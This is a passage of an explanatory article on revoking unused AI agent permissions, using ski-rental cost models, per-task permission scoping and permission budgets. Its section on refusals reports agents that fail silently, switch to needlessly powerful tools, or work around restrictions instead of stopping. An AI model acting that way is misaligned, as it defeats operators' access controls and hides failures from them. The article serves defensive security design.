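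Choosing the window at random can improve the average result. Karlin, Manasse and McGeoch showed in *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems* that random choices can bring the ratio for problems of this kind down to e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. For each gap, the operator draws a new window w between 0 and C/E, with a probability density proportional to e^(wE/C). In the example, the windows average 35 days, so if the need never returns, the average loss is 35 units instead of 60, though the loss in any one case can still be close to 60.

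The restoration cost has to include the damage from not having the capability as well as the administrator's time. The database-restore tool averts a loss of 1,000 units and has an exposure cost of 30 units a year, so the rule gives a window of 33 years.

A rule that guards against the worst case can cost more than necessary when the operator knows something about demand. Suppose the agent needs the 60-unit capability at random, once a year on average. Removing it immediately after each use costs 60 units per gap, while the 60-day window costs about 106 on average. If the rate is steady and known, waiting has no benefit, so the operator should either always keep the capability or always remove it immediately.

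Antoniadis and colleagues combine the two approaches by using a forecast while limiting the harm if it is wrong. Their method keeps the expected cost to at most

ρ × best possible cost + μ × forecast error

The forecast error is the exposure cost accrued over the difference between the predicted and actual wait. An operator who trusts the forecast completely has ρ = 1 and μ = 1, while one who ignores it has ρ = 1.58 and μ = 0. Between these, accepting ρ = 1.16 reduces μ to about 0.38. An operator can therefore avoid more than half of the penalty for a wrong forecast by accepting a slightly worse result when the forecast is right.

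The ski-rental idea also applies to removal in stages, as it does to computers with several levels of sleep. A deeper level uses less power but takes more energy to wake from. Suppose a disabled capability still adds 0.1 units of expected loss a day, because its credential could leak, and takes 9 units to restore. A deleted one adds no daily loss but takes 60 units to restore.

At each moment, the operator should put the capability in the state that would have had the lowest cost from the start if the gap ended now. Keeping it active for t days costs t, disabling it from the start costs 0.1t + 9, and deleting it from the start costs 60, so the operator should disable it after 10 days and delete it after 510. If the need returns, the total cost is again at most twice the lowest possible, because the exposure cost so far equals the lowest of the three costs and restoring the capability can't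 cost more than that.

A yearly job could still run under this schedule, but the agent would lose access 10 days after each run, and someone would have to spend 9 units to restore it the next year.

### What agents do when they meet a refusal

An agent that lacks a permission may stop and report the problem, ask for access, deliver worse work without mentioning why, or turn to another tool, perhaps a more powerful one. Soft removal causes only a delay if the agent stops or asks for access.

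Suppose that when an agent is refused access to a tool, it requests access 70% of the time, with a loss of 5 units per request. Another 20% of the time it fails silently, and the loss reaches 200 units by the time somebody notices. The other 10% of the time it uses a broader tool, with an expected loss of 100 units. The average loss per refusal is then 3.5 + 40 + 10 = 53.5 units, more than ten times the loss from a request. If a clearer error message turned three quarters of the silent failures into requests, the average would fall to about 24 units.

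The best evidence on agents that turn to more powerful tools comes from Yang and colleagues' 544 scenarios, in which agents switched needlessly more often after repeated failures. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates of needlessly powerful tool use, such as 46% for DeepSeek-v3.2. But the failures were temporary errors, so the results are only indirect evidence of how agents respond when they are refused permission. An agent might treat "permission denied" as a clearer reason to stop, or as a stronger reason to try something else. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

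Yang and colleagues found that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably reduce the use of needlessly powerful tools. Training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests cut its score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of using needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer tools with fewer privileges helped, though less so after a tool had failed. Training aimed specifically at this overuse worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0% with almost no loss on general tests.

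Before removing a tool, an operator should therefore check what the agent could use instead. If the agent loses a narrow tool but keeps a broader one that does the same job, the removal may increase the exposure cost. Removing the broad tool first is safer. Refusals can also guide the agent towards a better choice. In the system Parkinson and colleagues propose, each refusal comes with a reason and any cheaper alternative, and repeated requests become more expensive.

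### Permissions for one task at a time

Per-task permissions avoid the need to choose a window. The system grants permissions when a task begins and withdraws them when it ends, so it doesn't matter how long ago the agent last used a tool. A yearly job gets its permissions on the day it runs, and a hijacked agent can't use the payment permission while it is summarising a document. Surapani and colleagues argue for checking authority even more often, at each tool call.

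The case for this approach is strong because it limits exposure during busy periods as well as idle ones. A 90-day rule never removes a powerful tool that the agent uses every week, even though most of its tasks don't need it.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that organisations couldn't change employees' access for every task because it would take too much time. An agent's task arrives as text, so a small model can read it and predict which permissions the task needs in a fraction of a second.

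Noyan tested this on 600 synthetic office tasks, using 500 to train the model and 100 to test it. The 15 permissions fell into three risk levels, and the most dangerous level was weighted three times as heavily as the least dangerous. Limits based on the agent's department removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure created by granting all 15 permissions for every task. Adding the model's prediction for each task raised this to 84.4%.

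Some of that reduction came from withholding permissions that tasks needed. The model left 21% of tasks without at least one necessary permission, and adding the department limits raised this to 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, missed necessary permissions in only 11% of tasks at the standard setting, but it gave surplus permissions to 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model.

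Before the tests, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and at least 90% of grants had to be correct, on average across the 15 permissions. No setting of either model met both conditions. Using a fixed list instead of a prediction for one troublesome permission, sending email outside the company, reduced the small model's share of tasks lacking a needed permission from 21% to 18%.

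At a rate of 21%, an agent that does 100 tasks a day will lack a permission it needs in about 21 of them. If each missing permission does 1 unit of harm, the system is worthwhile only if it reduces exposure by more than 21 units a day. A reduction that large is plausible for an agent that makes large payments, but not for one that mostly reads price lists.

An operator can measure the harm these denials would do in advance by logging them without enforcing them. The trial is much more informative here than for a rule based on non-use, because the model makes a new prediction for every task. Two weeks at 100 tasks a day would test 1,400 predictions.

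People can approve missing permissions by hand, but they may stop paying attention. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been legitimate, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who approves 20 ordinary requests a day could easily approve a malicious one.

Parkinson and colleagues propose reducing the number of prompts by letting an agent borrow permissions within limits its owner sets in advance. In their example, it can borrow read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20. Borrowed permissions use up a budget even when the agent isn't using them, so it has a reason to return them early. An agent that diagnoses a failed build before borrowing write access, then returns everything when it finishes, uses 93 units of its budget. Borrowing both kinds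 of access for 20 minutes at the start would use 240. These figures come from an illustrative simulation, and whether real agents would change their behavior to save budget is still an open question.

Someone also has to decide which permissions the agent may request. An attacker who can alter a task's description may be able to obtain any of them, and Noyan's tests included only legitimate tasks. The operator therefore still needs a rule for removing permissions that the agent never requests, but the rule can allow a longer period of non-use, because an attacker has to obtain a permission before misusing it. If this reduces the exposure cost from 1 unit a day to 0.1, and restoration still costs 60 units, the ski-rental window grows from 60 days to 600, long enough to cover a yearly job.
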